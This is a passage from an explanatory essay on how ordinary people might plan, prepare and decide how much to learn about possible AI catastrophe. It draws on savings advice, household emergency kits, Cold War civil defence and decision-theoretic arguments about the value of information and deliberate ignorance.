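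### Plans that hold up in every likely future

Zvi Mowshowitz turned a similar attitude into practical advice in 2023. He thinks a normal life is worth living even for someone who believes that doom is very likely and fairly close. He describes how some of the RAND Corporation staff who planned American nuclear strategy didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. He thinks their fear was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, but the war didn't come and they still had to retire.

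Their mistake suggests choosing plans that are tolerable in every likely future. To do this, a person lists the futures they take seriously, considers how each plan would turn out in each one, and rejects any plan that would be ruinous in one of them. Suppose the futures are a fairly ordinary world, one in which AI has upended jobs and prices, and one in which everyone is dead. Spending everything now leads to poverty in the first two and buys some extra fun before the third. Saving works well in the ordinary world and probably helps in the upended one. In the third, the saver has only missed some fun. Extinction therefore has less influence on the choice than people expect, because no plan leaves anyone better off afterwards.

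The risk does have some influence on how much to save. If Christiano's 15% over three years meant a 15% chance that everyone dies, which is gloomier than his view, someone saving for retirement would have an 85% chance of being alive after three years. That has about the same effect as taking five percentage points off the yearly return on their savings. It is a good reason to save a little less and take a big holiday sooner, but not to reach 70 with no savings. Zvi similarly advises people to save most, but not all, of what they otherwise would. He points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax, so they could still get to the money if things became strange.

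*Donating 80 While It Still Counts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the other side. The writer's family is drawing down its savings to give to charity, though stock market gains still raised its net worth by 18% after inflation in one year. The writer thinks the savings would improve the family's life in only one of roughly three possible futures, a basically normal world that seems less and less likely. This makes sense for a family that already has plenty and wants to give money away, but a household with two months' wages saved would need that money most if AI took someone's job.

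Zvi is firmer about debt. He rejects the suggestion that anyone who truly expects the end of the world should borrow heavily and never repay. He argues that a loan due in 2033 provides extra money only if the borrower doesn't intend to repay it, and that if the world is still here in 2033, the borrower is in real trouble. He makes an exception for a mortgage, which lets people borrow a lot on good terms, but warns that a house ties them to one place. He also doesn't recommend giving up on the future to have a good time, which he thinks is fun for a week or a month and then feels empty. The in.gr article *Καταφύγια, όργια και ξηρά τροφή* (2025), a Greek account of a Business Insider report, describes Americans who have tried this, spending their savings because they expect AI to kill everyone.

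Deciding whether to have children is harder, because people can't keep that option open forever. Zvi says people should still have them, since he would much rather exist for a bit than never exist, and since children give their parents something to protect. A reader who replied to *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* on LessWrong had decided against having children because they might die early. The rule about likely futures can't settle this, because Zvi and this reader disagree about whether a short life is a good thing to give someone. In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman suggests that would-be parents ask how much of their wish for children depends on the distant future, such as seeing them grow up or having grandchildren. A couple who mainly look forward to the years with a small child have less reason to hesitate.

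Zvi advises people to consider AI when they choose a new job but not to abandon the one they have. He expected those who learned to use AI well to stay ahead for longer. His suggestion to learn to code is probably the most outdated part of his advice, now that AI companies are trying to automate their own engineers' work, although he said that people would have bigger worries if AI wiped out coding jobs.

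When Zvi gave this advice in 2023, he wrote that even the most extreme forecasts he had seen left enough time for reckless borrowing to catch up with people. Nikola Jurkovic's forecast of superintelligence in early 2028 might not leave that much time. But it is a forecast of a technology, not of everyone's death, and Zvi now warns against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027. People who are unsure of the date can still use Zvi's rule. It suits Rodriguez's listeners less well, since someone who could reduce the danger has reason to accept a plan that would hurt their own career. Zvi makes a similar exception for the few people who could affect the outcome.

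### Whether non-specialists should keep out of the argument

An ordinary life can include politics, but the blogger lsusr thinks AI is the wrong political cause for most people. *Don't Look Up*, lsusr's answer to a friend who asked how a cashier or a waitress should think about machine learning, separates threats that scientists understand from those they don't. Solving overfishing only takes political will, because if everyone fished less there would be more fish for everyone. But the smartest people lsusr knows disagree about what will happen with AI, so lsusr doubts that non-experts "turning the debate political" would help, "at least for now". The essay suggests campaigning instead for a carbon tax, or for limits on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It also recommends giving to poverty relief, because a non-technical donor can't easily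 tell which AI safety groups are any good.

This worry has some basis. Once an issue divides the parties, voters may start to take their views on it from their party, and a law written in a panic may restrict the wrong systems for years. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who say AI is developing too fast already differ by 22 points. Marius Hobbhahn believes that only company staff and a few people in government have any influence. If he is right, non-specialists have a further reason to stay out, because they would be spending their evenings on something they can't change.

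But Hobbhahn's argument is hard to reconcile with lsusr's. If the public is too weak to improve AI policy, it is probably also too weak to worsen it. Both can be right only if outsiders can push policy in bad directions more easily than in good ones. That is possible, because blocking a bill takes less skill than drafting one, but lsusr doesn't argue for it.

The most important reply is that keeping the public out is also a political choice. Experts may be undecided, but the companies are still building, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. John Palfrey (2026) writes in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* that decades of experience show self-regulation by giant technology companies doesn't protect people. Palfrey works at the MacArthur Foundation, which funds groups that press for public control of AI. He points out that most people never asked for what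 these companies are selling, and he wants the question settled "in the public square".

The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, says he isn't qualified to judge how fast computing will progress, but he doesn't think he needs to be. A city prepares for a hurricane without knowing whether it will hit, and he would prepare for AI in the same way, with stronger unions, better unemployment benefits, much higher taxes on the rich and strict regulation of the industry. If the sceptics turn out to be right, he says, the goal of avoiding an apocalypse will still have been met.

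Taxes and regulations burden some people even if the hurricane never comes. Nolan, who writes mostly about labour and inequality, sees them as no-regrets actions, meaning steps worth taking whether or not the feared event happens, but a voter who dislikes wealth taxes would regret them. His argument works better for narrower questions. People can have a view on who should pay when a company's AI agents break into another company, or on how much risk a business may impose on its neighbours, without a theory of superintelligence. lsusr's suggestions are also more contentious than they look, since virologists have argued for years about which gain-of-function experiments are worth the danger.

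### Preparing a household

lsusr also tells readers to plan only for disasters they can do something about. Nobody can prepare for a rogue superintelligence, but anyone can store three days' food and water in case of an earthquake or a cyberattack. In autumn 2026 many people decided to do so. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) describes a week in November when Outlook email and Apple Pay both failed and the authorities grounded flights across the United States. According to Newman (2026), in *5 Ways To Prepare For a Real Everything Breakdown*, experts doubt that anyone coordinated the failures. They think it more likely that AI was finding holes in outdated software and that operators were rushing to fix them.

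On 21 November Ron Lieber of the New York Times published an article on preparing for AI-related disasters and other digital breakdowns. So many friends and relatives forwarded it to Palfrey that he expected a rush on battery packs and road atlases. He bought a battery pack himself, and he also called for legal limits on AI companies. Teri Brown, a 47-year-old near Denver who worries about AI and the power grid, has gone further, with freeze-dried food and two 55-gallon water tanks. Preparing for AI disasters is a recent change. In The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023), the head of a Texas bunker company said he didn't think a single customer had brought up AI.

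Official advice is more modest. The British government's "Be Ready" campaign, which began on 22 October, asks households to keep enough supplies for three days without normal services. Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* lists tinned or dried food, bottled water, a torch, batteries, a first aid kit, medicines, blankets and a radio that works without the mains. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) adds that people who can look after themselves for three days leave the emergency services free to help those who can't. Only 13% of Britons feel prepared and only 23% own an FM radio, according to a government survey of 10,791 people reported in Fakti.bg's *Britons urged to stock up on food, radios amid cyberattacks*.

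Three days is a convention, which France, Ireland and the Netherlands also use. The Californian city of Piedmont asks for 14 gallons of water per person in *Pack a home disaster supply kit*, enough for two weeks at the usual American allowance of a gallon a day. Deanne Criswell, who ran the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) under President Biden, told the public radio network NPR that one list can't suit everybody. She also advised against panic buying, which had already begun. After a Maine prepper mentioned an emergency radio in a video, it sold out on Amazon within two days.

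NerdWallet's *4 Ways to Prep Your Finances Before the Next Tech Outage* recommends keeping a week's spending in small notes, an account or card with a second bank, and a printed list of account numbers. A financial planner's client who kept everything at one bank couldn't buy petrol when its system failed. Cash won't work everywhere, though. In *هل حان الوقت لدس النقود تحت الفراش؟*, the columnist Claer Barrett reports that one in seven British shops went cashless in the past year, even as Britons have withdrawn £225 million more than expected since the campaign began. She keeps some cash but thinks regulators, banks and world leaders have to deal with the larger threat, starting with the AI companies.

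### Civil defence and its critics

Governments gave households similar advice during the Cold War. In the early 1950s an American film taught schoolchildren to "duck and cover" beneath their desks, and in 1961 President Kennedy urged families to prepare fallout shelters, though few built one. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to use doors and mattresses to turn part of a house into a refuge.

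Critics of the British government's civil defence booklet *Protect and Survive* thought its advice was useless, and dangerous because it made nuclear war look survivable. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. He was also answering the military historian Michael Howard, who had argued that Britain's threat to use nuclear weapons wasn't credible unless its people had some protection. Thompson thought the government was getting its citizens used to the idea of a war that it ought to be preventing.

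The charge that such precautions are useless was only partly fair. Nothing protects a family close to an exploding hydrogen bomb, and a large attack would destroy the hospitals and farms that survivors need. But people further away can avoid much of the radiation by staying indoors. FEMA's *Shelter-in-Place for Nuclear/Radiological Event* explains that fallout generally starts to collect about 10 minutes after the explosion, which leaves time to reach the basement or the middle of a brick or concrete building. American officials advise staying there for 24 hours unless the authorities say otherwise. This could save many lives after a single bomb, such as one set off by a terrorist.

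Thompson's other charge applies when a government prepares its people for a disaster that it might itself start. It is a weak objection to storing bottled water for a blackout, since that doesn't make ministers more willing to have one. It is a stronger objection in the case of AI if governments hand out checklists instead of regulating the companies.

### What each precaution is good for

| Step | Disasters it helps with | No-regrets action? |
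|---|---|---|
| Three days of food, water and medicines | Storms, blackouts, payment failures | Yes, if the household uses up the food |
| Two weeks or more of food and water | Long outages, a pandemic, fallout | Where there is room and local risks justify it |
| Torch, radio and phone charger | Blackouts, network failures, a nuclear explosion | Yes |
| Printed accounts, contacts and documents | Bank outages, fire, a stolen phone | Yes, if kept safe |
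| A week's cash | Card and cash machine failures | Mostly, though thieves can take it |
| A second bank account or card | One bank's failure | Yes |
| Two-step logins and a credit freeze | Fraud and hacking | Yes, both are free |
| Swapping numbers with neighbours | Almost any local emergency | Yes |
| Knowing the nearest solid building | A nuclear explosion some distance away | Yes |
| Several months' savings | Job loss, illness, economic upheaval | Yes, for those who can afford it |
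| A generator | Long blackouts | Only where these are common |
| A home shelter against germs | A severe engineered pandemic | No |

The last and most ambitious step is to build a shelter. According to in.gr, "Henry" (a pseudonym), an AI safety researcher in San Francisco, puts the chance that AI becomes a threat to human existence in the next few years at 50%. He is putting together a shelter with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years' food, and expects to pay less than $10,000. It might get him through a terrible pandemic if enough people outside also survived to restart farms and factories. Most people would find it a poor use of the money.

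None of the twelve steps would help against extinction. If AI systems controlled the Earth in the way Christiano describes, they could wait until Henry's food ran out, so buying a generator to feel safe from that would be a waste of money.

Smaller disasters are a better reason to prepare, because they are far more likely and AI may make some of them more common. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050 at 62%. Such an event could be a cyberattack that cuts off power or water to a region for weeks while the rest of the country keeps working. A household with supplies would be much better off, and would leave more help for its neighbours. Ordinary weather can also cause long outages. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a financial planner in Asheville, North Carolina, went three weeks without power and six weeks without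 water.

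## The case that accurate beliefs are worth having even when you cannot act

Households that have stored water and printed their bank details have done most of what they can about smaller disasters. Reading more about AI is unlikely to change these preparations, so they could reasonably stop. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, provides a strong argument for doing so.

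The argument concerns the *value of information*, which is how much better people can expect their decisions to turn out if they learn something first. Information that changes no decision has no value in this sense. In *Value of Science 105*, Kuwayama (2021) imagines an expensive system that accurately predicts whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. The prediction might save everyone if engineers can deflect the asteroid, but it does society little good if nobody can do anything, even though it settles an enormously important question.

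Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, seems to be like someone watching the asteroid approach. Anyone who thinks he should still learn about AI has to show either that some decision depends on what he learns, or that the truth is worth knowing even if no decision depends on it.

### When free information improves a decision

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that people who can learn something before making a decision, without giving anything up to learn it, should never expect to do worse by learning it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race, when a probability based on only one fact, such as who the jockey is, can also be calculated correctly.

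Others had reached similar results earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version in a two-page note he never published, and how the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town the next day to take pictures that need fine weather. A free weather forecast can't make the photographer's plans worse on average, because the photographer can ignore it, and it helps if a forecast of rain would be a good reason to stay at home.

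To prove this in general, let *h* stand for a way the world might be (fine or wet), *e* for something the photographer might observe (a forecast of sun or of rain), *a* for an act, and *u(a, h)* for how well that act turns out in that world. P stands for probability and Σ for a sum. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for all cases, so the best result they can expect is

max over *a* of [ Σ over *h* of P(*h*) × *u(a, h)* ]

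Someone who looks first can pick a different act after each observation, and can expect

Σ over *e* of P(*e*) × max over *a* of [ Σ over *h* of P(*h* given *e*) × *u(a, h)* ]

After any particular observation, the best act given that observation does at least as well as the single act the other person chose. The total over all observations is therefore at least as large, and the two totals are equal only if the same act is best whatever is observed.

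Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. Suppose a government wants its citizens to keep as much income as possible. If it chooses the best tax schedule for each American state, every state does at least as well as it would under a single national schedule, so the country as a whole does too.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several conditions that Good's theorem depends on. The person must aim for the best average result, and must be sure that they will revise their beliefs correctly and choose sensibly afterwards. Looking must not change the thing they are looking at, as it does when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. Ahmed and Salow add that "free" information must take no time and use up no other opportunities, as well as cost no money, and that learning is better only on average, since a tip can mislead.

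Good's theorem doesn't prove that Theusch should spend his evenings reading about AI, because it assumes that getting information takes no time. If its other conditions hold, though, what he learns has some value whenever it might change what he does. He then has to compare that value with the value of other ways he could spend the evenings.

### A worked example

Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.1. Someone who hasn't prepared would lose 100 units, which could be thousands of dollars. Someone who has prepared would lose 40, and preparing costs 5. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 without preparing and 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 with preparing, so preparing is the better choice without further information.

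A perfect forecast lets the person prepare only when the disaster is coming. They then lose 45 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so their expected loss falls from 9 to 4.5, and the forecast is worth 4.5. The whole gain comes from the nine times in ten when no disaster is coming and the person avoids losing 5 units on preparation. A forecast of disaster doesn't reduce their loss, because they would have prepared anyway.

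*The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook treatment, explains that imperfect information can't be worth more than perfect information. Suppose a warning system catches 80% of disasters but also gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where none is coming. For someone who prepares only after a warning, the system lowers the expected loss from 9 to 6.05, so it is worth 2.95. The forecasts of AI catastrophe that specialists argue about are probably far less reliable than this system.

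In the example, preparing saves 60 units if the disaster comes and costs 5, so it makes sense whenever the probability is above about 8%. Someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 15% after a month of reading will make the same choice as before. Information therefore does little to improve decisions about no-regrets actions. If storing water makes sense on every forecast, a new forecast won't change the decision to store it.

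Now suppose preparing doesn't reduce the loss. The person expects to lose 10 with or without the forecast, so the forecast is worth 0, as it was for the people who couldn't deflect the asteroid.

The result changes if preparing might start to work. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that it will become effective before the disaster, perhaps because someone develops a vaccine. The person will find out whether this has happened before choosing whether to prepare, but they can get the forecast only now. The forecast is worth 4.5 if preparing works, so it is worth 0.2 × 4.5, or 0.9, today. This is *option value*, the value of being able to act well later if a chance appears. If the person had to choose without finding out, the forecast would still be worth 0.7.

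| Situation | Expected loss without the forecast | Expected loss with it | Worth of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing works, perfect forecast | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Preparing works, imperfect forecast | 9 | 6.05 | 2.95 |
| Preparing never works | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 chance that preparing will start to work, perfect forecast | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.9 |

### Staying ready for a chance to act

In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky makes a similar case for people who have nothing useful to do yet. He published it on Cold Takes in September 2021 to end a series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of AI that transforms the world at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

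Writers who want attention for a neglected problem usually end with a call to action, but Karnofsky thought it unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He admitted to feeling "underqualified and ignorant about what to do next", so he asked readers to do anything that seemed good on almost any view, and otherwise to put themselves "in a better position to take important actions when the time comes". He suggested learning about AI, science and national security, moving towards a relevant career when an opportunity came up, and getting to know people with the same interests.

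He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills, because people in his position often needed someone with particular expertise and didn't know who had it. In 2024 he added a note recommending a newer census run by 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy, according to the description of a podcast episode called *The most important century*.

Readers who followed his advice in 2021 had about five years to learn the subject before Nikola Jurkovic and Luisa Rodriguez began counting the remaining time in months. But this is an advantage only if they couldn't have caught up quickly later. Fallout is a clear case where learning early is better. In the minutes before it arrives, few people will have time to look up whether they are safer in a car or in the middle of a brick building.

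People have more time to learn about AI. A newcomer needs only a couple of dozen hours of reading, and a job opening or a bill in Congress usually lasts for weeks. Someone could ignore the subject now and catch up within a couple of months, but only if they noticed the opportunity. A person who has never heard that companies can screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences is unlikely to notice a public consultation about it.

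Knowledge also goes out of date. What someone learned in 2021 about the best AI models of the time is nearly useless now, while knowing who makes the decisions and why they disagree has stayed useful for longer. A person who wants to be ready could learn the outline once and check every few months whether it has changed, which takes far less effort than following the news every day.

The chance of ever using the knowledge makes the biggest difference. If Theusch has a 1% chance of being able to do something useful about AI, instead of 20%, the 0.9 in the example falls to 0.045, which may not be worth an evening. A 19-year-old who hasn't yet chosen what to study has a much better chance, so the same evening is worth more to her.

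### Small decisions, and decisions that other people make

Theusch can't control AI, but he can control several things that depend on it. Whether driverless trucks take over Interstate 35 in three years or in fifteen could affect whether he should retrain, pay off his debts faster or take extra work while there is plenty of it. A more accurate forecast could improve each of these choices. If it improved ten such choices by 0.3 units each, it would be worth 3 units, more than three times the option value in the example.

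People may want to know about an outcome they can't change because knowing affects their other decisions. A patient with an incurable illness, for example, might want to hear the diagnosis in order to write a will, make peace with a brother or take a holiday this year instead of next.

People can't foresee all the decisions they will face in the next ten years, so it is hard to tell which facts they will need. This is a reason to build a good *world model*, a connected set of beliefs about how the world works and what is likely to happen. Knowing how quickly companies adopt new machines, for example, could help someone plan a pension, advise a daughter on her choice of degree and decide how to vote. Some parts of the AI debate are more useful than others. For Theusch, the plans of trucking companies probably matter more than the probability of extinction, which should have only a modest effect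 on how much he saves.

Information can also help when someone else makes the decision. Kuwayama describes a study of satellite images that reveal toxic algae in lakes. The scientists who analyse such images can't close a lake, but the managers of one lake used the satellite data to close it seven days earlier than they otherwise would have, and 400 fewer people had symptoms of illness.

In the same way, a non-specialist may know someone who works at a DNA company or sits on a city council. The expected benefit of telling that person something is the chance that they act on it multiplied by the good the action would do, and it counts only if they wouldn't have found out anyway. An engineer at a DNA company has probably already heard of engineered pandemics. A cousin who organises conferences may not know that AI safety groups need people to run events, so telling her could make more difference.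 People pass on mistakes as easily as facts, so the benefit also depends on the non-specialist being right.

### Whether knowledge is valuable in itself

Imagine a woman of 90 who has settled her affairs, has nobody to advise and will never again make a decision that depends on AI. It might still be better for her to have a true picture of the danger than a false one. If so, knowledge has *final value*, meaning it is worth having for its own sake.

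Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and warned early about superintelligent AI, gives three motives for seeking the truth in *Why Truth?* (2006): curiosity, usefulness and morality. Curious people pick questions they enjoy, while people who want the truth for its uses pick questions by the value of information. People who feel a moral duty to seek the truth pick questions they consider important, and are more likely to think others should seek it too.

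Yudkowsky finds a special purity in curiosity as a motive for seeking truth. He also accepts the moral ideal, but he fears that people who treat clear thinking as a duty will copy its manners without checking whether their answers are right. His example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who calmly gives the odds of survival to four significant digits even though his figures are wildly wrong.

People who can't act on their beliefs lack one way of discovering mistakes. Someone who builds an aeroplane on a false theory will find out when it falls from the sky. Curiosity doesn't require such a test, and Yudkowsky observes in *Why Truth?* that campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied it just as well as science. Grimm (2008) quotes a similar remark by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who thought the urge to understand was so strong that people often turn to myths when they lack reliable knowledge.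 Someone who reads about AI catastrophe only out of curiosity may never make a choice that exposes a mistake, and an exciting false story may please them as much as an accurate one.

Several philosophers think that knowledge is worth having for its own sake, even when it has no practical use. *Epistemic Normativity* (Grimm, 2009) quotes Alvin Goldman, who points out that people are fascinated by the extinction of the dinosaurs although knowing its cause would have no material effect on their lives. It also quotes William Alston, who cites Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know. If the dinosaurs' extinction is worth understanding, the possible extinction of humans seems worth understanding too.

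But people can want something for its own sake without it being valuable for its own sake. A man may love collecting bottle tops even though they aren't important. Trivial truths are another difficulty. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined someone on a beach counting the grains in a handful of sand. That person would learn a new truth, but their life would hardly be better for it.

People who think true beliefs are valuable for their own sake can answer that some truths are worth far more than others, and that knowing the number of grains of sand is worth almost nothing. They then have to explain what makes a truth significant. If they say that it bears on things people care about, its value begins to look rather like usefulness.

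Cases of deception support the view that accurate beliefs are worth having even when you cannot act on them. Most people would say that a man whose wife and friends had only pretended to love him had a worse life than he thought, even if he died without finding out. His false belief was about something central to his life, unlike a mistake about the number of grains in a handful of sand. Someone who has spent 40 years planting a forest for later generations might feel that falsely believing those generations were safe would make their own life worse in the same way.

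Even if this is right, the value may be small. Wrenn's *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable* argues that truth is the least valuable of the things that are good in themselves, and suggests that it probably isn't one of them. If peace of mind is good in itself, it ranks above truth on this view, and the woman of 90 would have no strong reason to read something that kept her awake. If she is curious and would still sleep well, she loses nothing by reading it.

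### Experiments in which people paid for useless information

Psychologists can measure how much people want information they can't use. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reported two experiments, each with 40 students and staff from the University of Melbourne. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. Before learning the result, they chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over one at a time. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result.

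The experimenters told participants that their choice of cards couldn't change the results, which were already fixed. Watching the informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, depending on the round. The experimenters subtracted this from the prize after a win and charged nothing after a loss, so no one could end up losing money.

Someone who cared only about money would never have paid. In the first experiment, participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds and gave up 2.9% of the winnings available to them. They would have given up about 11% by choosing those cards every time. When the cards were free, participants chose them far more than half the time. They chose them less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. The second experiment, in which the cards turned over at different speeds, produced almost the same figures, 43% and 2.75%. People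 were slightly keener on the information when it came faster.

Some of the payments may have been slips, because participants had only two seconds to choose. Bennett and colleagues tested this by comparing two statistical models. Both allowed for random mistakes, but one also assumed that people dislike uncertainty and will pay to shorten it. That model was the better fit for 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment. Participants may also have paid because they found the random cards boring. To keep them watching, the experimenters made a white X appear in about a tenth of the rounds and fined anyone who missed it a dollar. Bennett and colleagues admit that this doesn't entirely rule out boredom.

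The experiments involved a few cents and a wait of half a minute or less, which are far lower stakes than the end of civilisation. Participants could at worst win nothing, so the experiments don't show whether people also want bad news, though Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred to learn sooner about an electric shock they couldn't avoid. The cards also settled the question within seconds, which reading about AI rarely does. A person who reads Paul Christiano and then Steven Pinker may finish less certain than they began. If people pay for information to escape uncertainty, this kind of reading may not give them what they want.

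The participants may instead have wanted information for its own sake. Bennett and colleagues point out that this would lead to the same choices as a dislike of uncertainty, so the two can't be told apart from behaviour alone. Pigeons and starlings also give up rewards for information they can't use. Bennett and colleagues suggest that this appetite could be useful in nature, where an animal often can't work out in advance what information it will need. If they are right, curiosity is a rough substitute for calculating option value, and what people experience as a love of truth may have evolved because it was useful.

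### When a more accurate picture does harm

Accurate information can also leave a person worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free, accurate plot summary would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice, so the reader is right to avoid it. Dread from learning about catastrophic risks could similarly spoil an ordinary evening with the children.

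Knowledge can also hurt when other people respond to it. A blackmailer can't pressure someone who never opens the letter, and a robber has no reason to threaten a cashier if he knows she doesn't have the combination to the safe. Philosophers have invented stranger cases involving a reliable predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise she has left it empty.

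Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the closed box. In evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Someone who follows this theory will refuse to look, because whatever they saw, they would then take both boxes, and people who take both nearly always find the closed one empty. Schwarz gives cases in which ignorance is also the better choice under the main rival theory, which counts only what an act causes. Generals and diplomats may sometimes face opponents who try to predict them like this, but nobody is setting traps for Theusch based on how much he reads about AI.

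Outside rules can also make information unwelcome. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, consider a manager who must make an expensive repair to a structure such as a bridge if its probability of failure exceeds a legal limit. The manager accepts more risk than society does, and the current estimate is just below the limit. An inspection might raise the estimate above the limit, so the manager may refuse a free inspection and even pay to avoid one.

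The people who drive across the bridge would want the inspection. If an AI company had to stop work whenever a test revealed a dangerous ability, it would have the same reason as the manager to avoid testing, which is a good reason to have outsiders do it. Ordinary people face smaller versions of this problem. A homeowner who has to tell buyers about any damp he knows of may decide not to have the walls tested.

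Ahmed and Salow give an example in which the observation itself misleads. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the viewer concludes that the hand is probably at an even number, when it is at an odd one. The same kind of mistake happens at every position. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, someone who glances at the clock first will always buy the losing bet.

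This example depends on a disputed account of what people learn from a glance. A viewer who knew for certain that their glance had narrowed the hand's position to exactly 52, 53 or 54 could work out that it was at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that people often can't tell exactly what their evidence is. A non-specialist who learns roughly how dangerous a technology is may be in a similar position if they then bet on a precise question that this knowledge can't settle, such as the year a disaster will happen. Ahmed and Salow advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way of doing that.

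Irrelevant detail wastes time. A man who has spent his evenings learning how companies trained every leading AI model may hold many more true beliefs about AI than a neighbour who knows only that her employer will automate the payroll department in the spring. But she is better placed to decide whether to accept another job.

Spreading true information can also cause harm or help someone to cause it, a risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an *information hazard* in a 2011 paper. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come from a general idea, such as that a chain reaction could power a bomb, or from drawing attention to the most dangerous facts people already know. Good's theorem doesn't cover these cases because it concerns what is best for the person who learns the information, and here other people use it to do harm.

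Information hazards therefore limit the case for telling others. Someone can explain to a member of Congress why DNA companies should screen orders, and can leave out the sequences the screening should catch. Few non-specialists know anything an attacker would find useful, so the limit is easy for them to respect. It is harder to judge whether a company is right to invoke the limit, as Anthropic did to defend redacting the evidence behind METR's estimate.

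## The case for not looking too closely

*Information avoidance* is choosing not to learn something that is available and free, or nearly free. People can do this without being lazy or afraid, as when a reader turns down a plot summary of a crime novel. Researchers who think it can be sensible often call it *deliberate ignorance*. Some of the arguments for avoiding warnings about catastrophic technology concern fear, but one of the oldest concerns time.

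### When study costs more than it returns

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that many voters know so little about politics because one vote almost never decides an election, so they gain almost nothing by choosing more carefully. Economists now call this *rational ignorance*.

Suppose a voter would be $10,000 better off if the better candidate won. Studying the candidates raises her chance of picking the right one by 20 percentage points, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Studying is then worth $10,000 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000,000 to her, or a fiftieth of a cent, which is less than the value of the time she would spend on even one evening of reading.

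Downs thought such a voter would still pick up facts at work, in conversation and while looking for entertainment, and would let parties and experts she trusted do much of the analysis. Ron Theusch is likely to hear about driverless trucks whether he studies AI or not.

If the voter also cares about other people, and thinks the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, the stakes rise to $30 billion and studying is worth $600. Rational ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for an unselfish voter, especially when the danger could kill everyone. But the $600 assumes that studying improves her vote by 20 percentage points, and a month of reading may improve it by much less on a question that Paul Christiano and Steven Pinker disagree about.

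Downs's voter would accept the same facts if somebody handed them to her, but other people would still refuse them. Alaoui, in *The value of useless information*, models people who may prefer to remain in doubt, and finds that voters can have an incentive to shield themselves from information. A theory that explains this has to take into account how it feels to know something.

### When waiting for something hurts

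In the simplest form of decision theory, only outcomes count, so a man who spends ten years dreading a war that never comes has lost nothing. In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy also counted what people feel while they wait, such as anxiety or hope. These feelings depend on what people believe, so information can make someone's life better or worse without changing any decision.

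Adding dread to the earlier example shows how. The disaster has a probability of 0.1 and would do 100 units of harm, or 40 after preparations that are themselves a burden of 5 units. Suppose this person would feel 30 units of dread if they were certain of the disaster and none if they were certain of safety. At present they rarely think about it, and their vague unease amounts to 1 unit.

A perfect forecast would bring bad news one time in ten, so people who look can expect 0.1 × 30 = 3 units of dread on average. If nothing they do can help, they lose 10 + 1 = 11 units by avoiding the subject and 10 + 3 = 13 by looking, so they are better off not knowing.

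The result reverses if preparing works. Someone who avoids the subject altogether never finds out that they could prepare, and still loses 11. Someone who looks into it prepares only when the disaster is coming, which lowers their expected loss to 4.5, or 7.5 after adding 3 units of dread.

Not knowing is more comfortable in this example only because the person worries so little beforehand. Someone who already lies awake over a 10% chance, with 8 units of dread, could expect relief from a forecast that brings good news nine times in ten. If dread rose in proportion to probability, the person would start at 3 units, and looking would not change that on average. So the argument from dread is strongest for people who aren't yet worried. The argument also depends on what there is to read, since a month of arguments about AI might leave someone's estimate at 10% while making them think about it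 every day.

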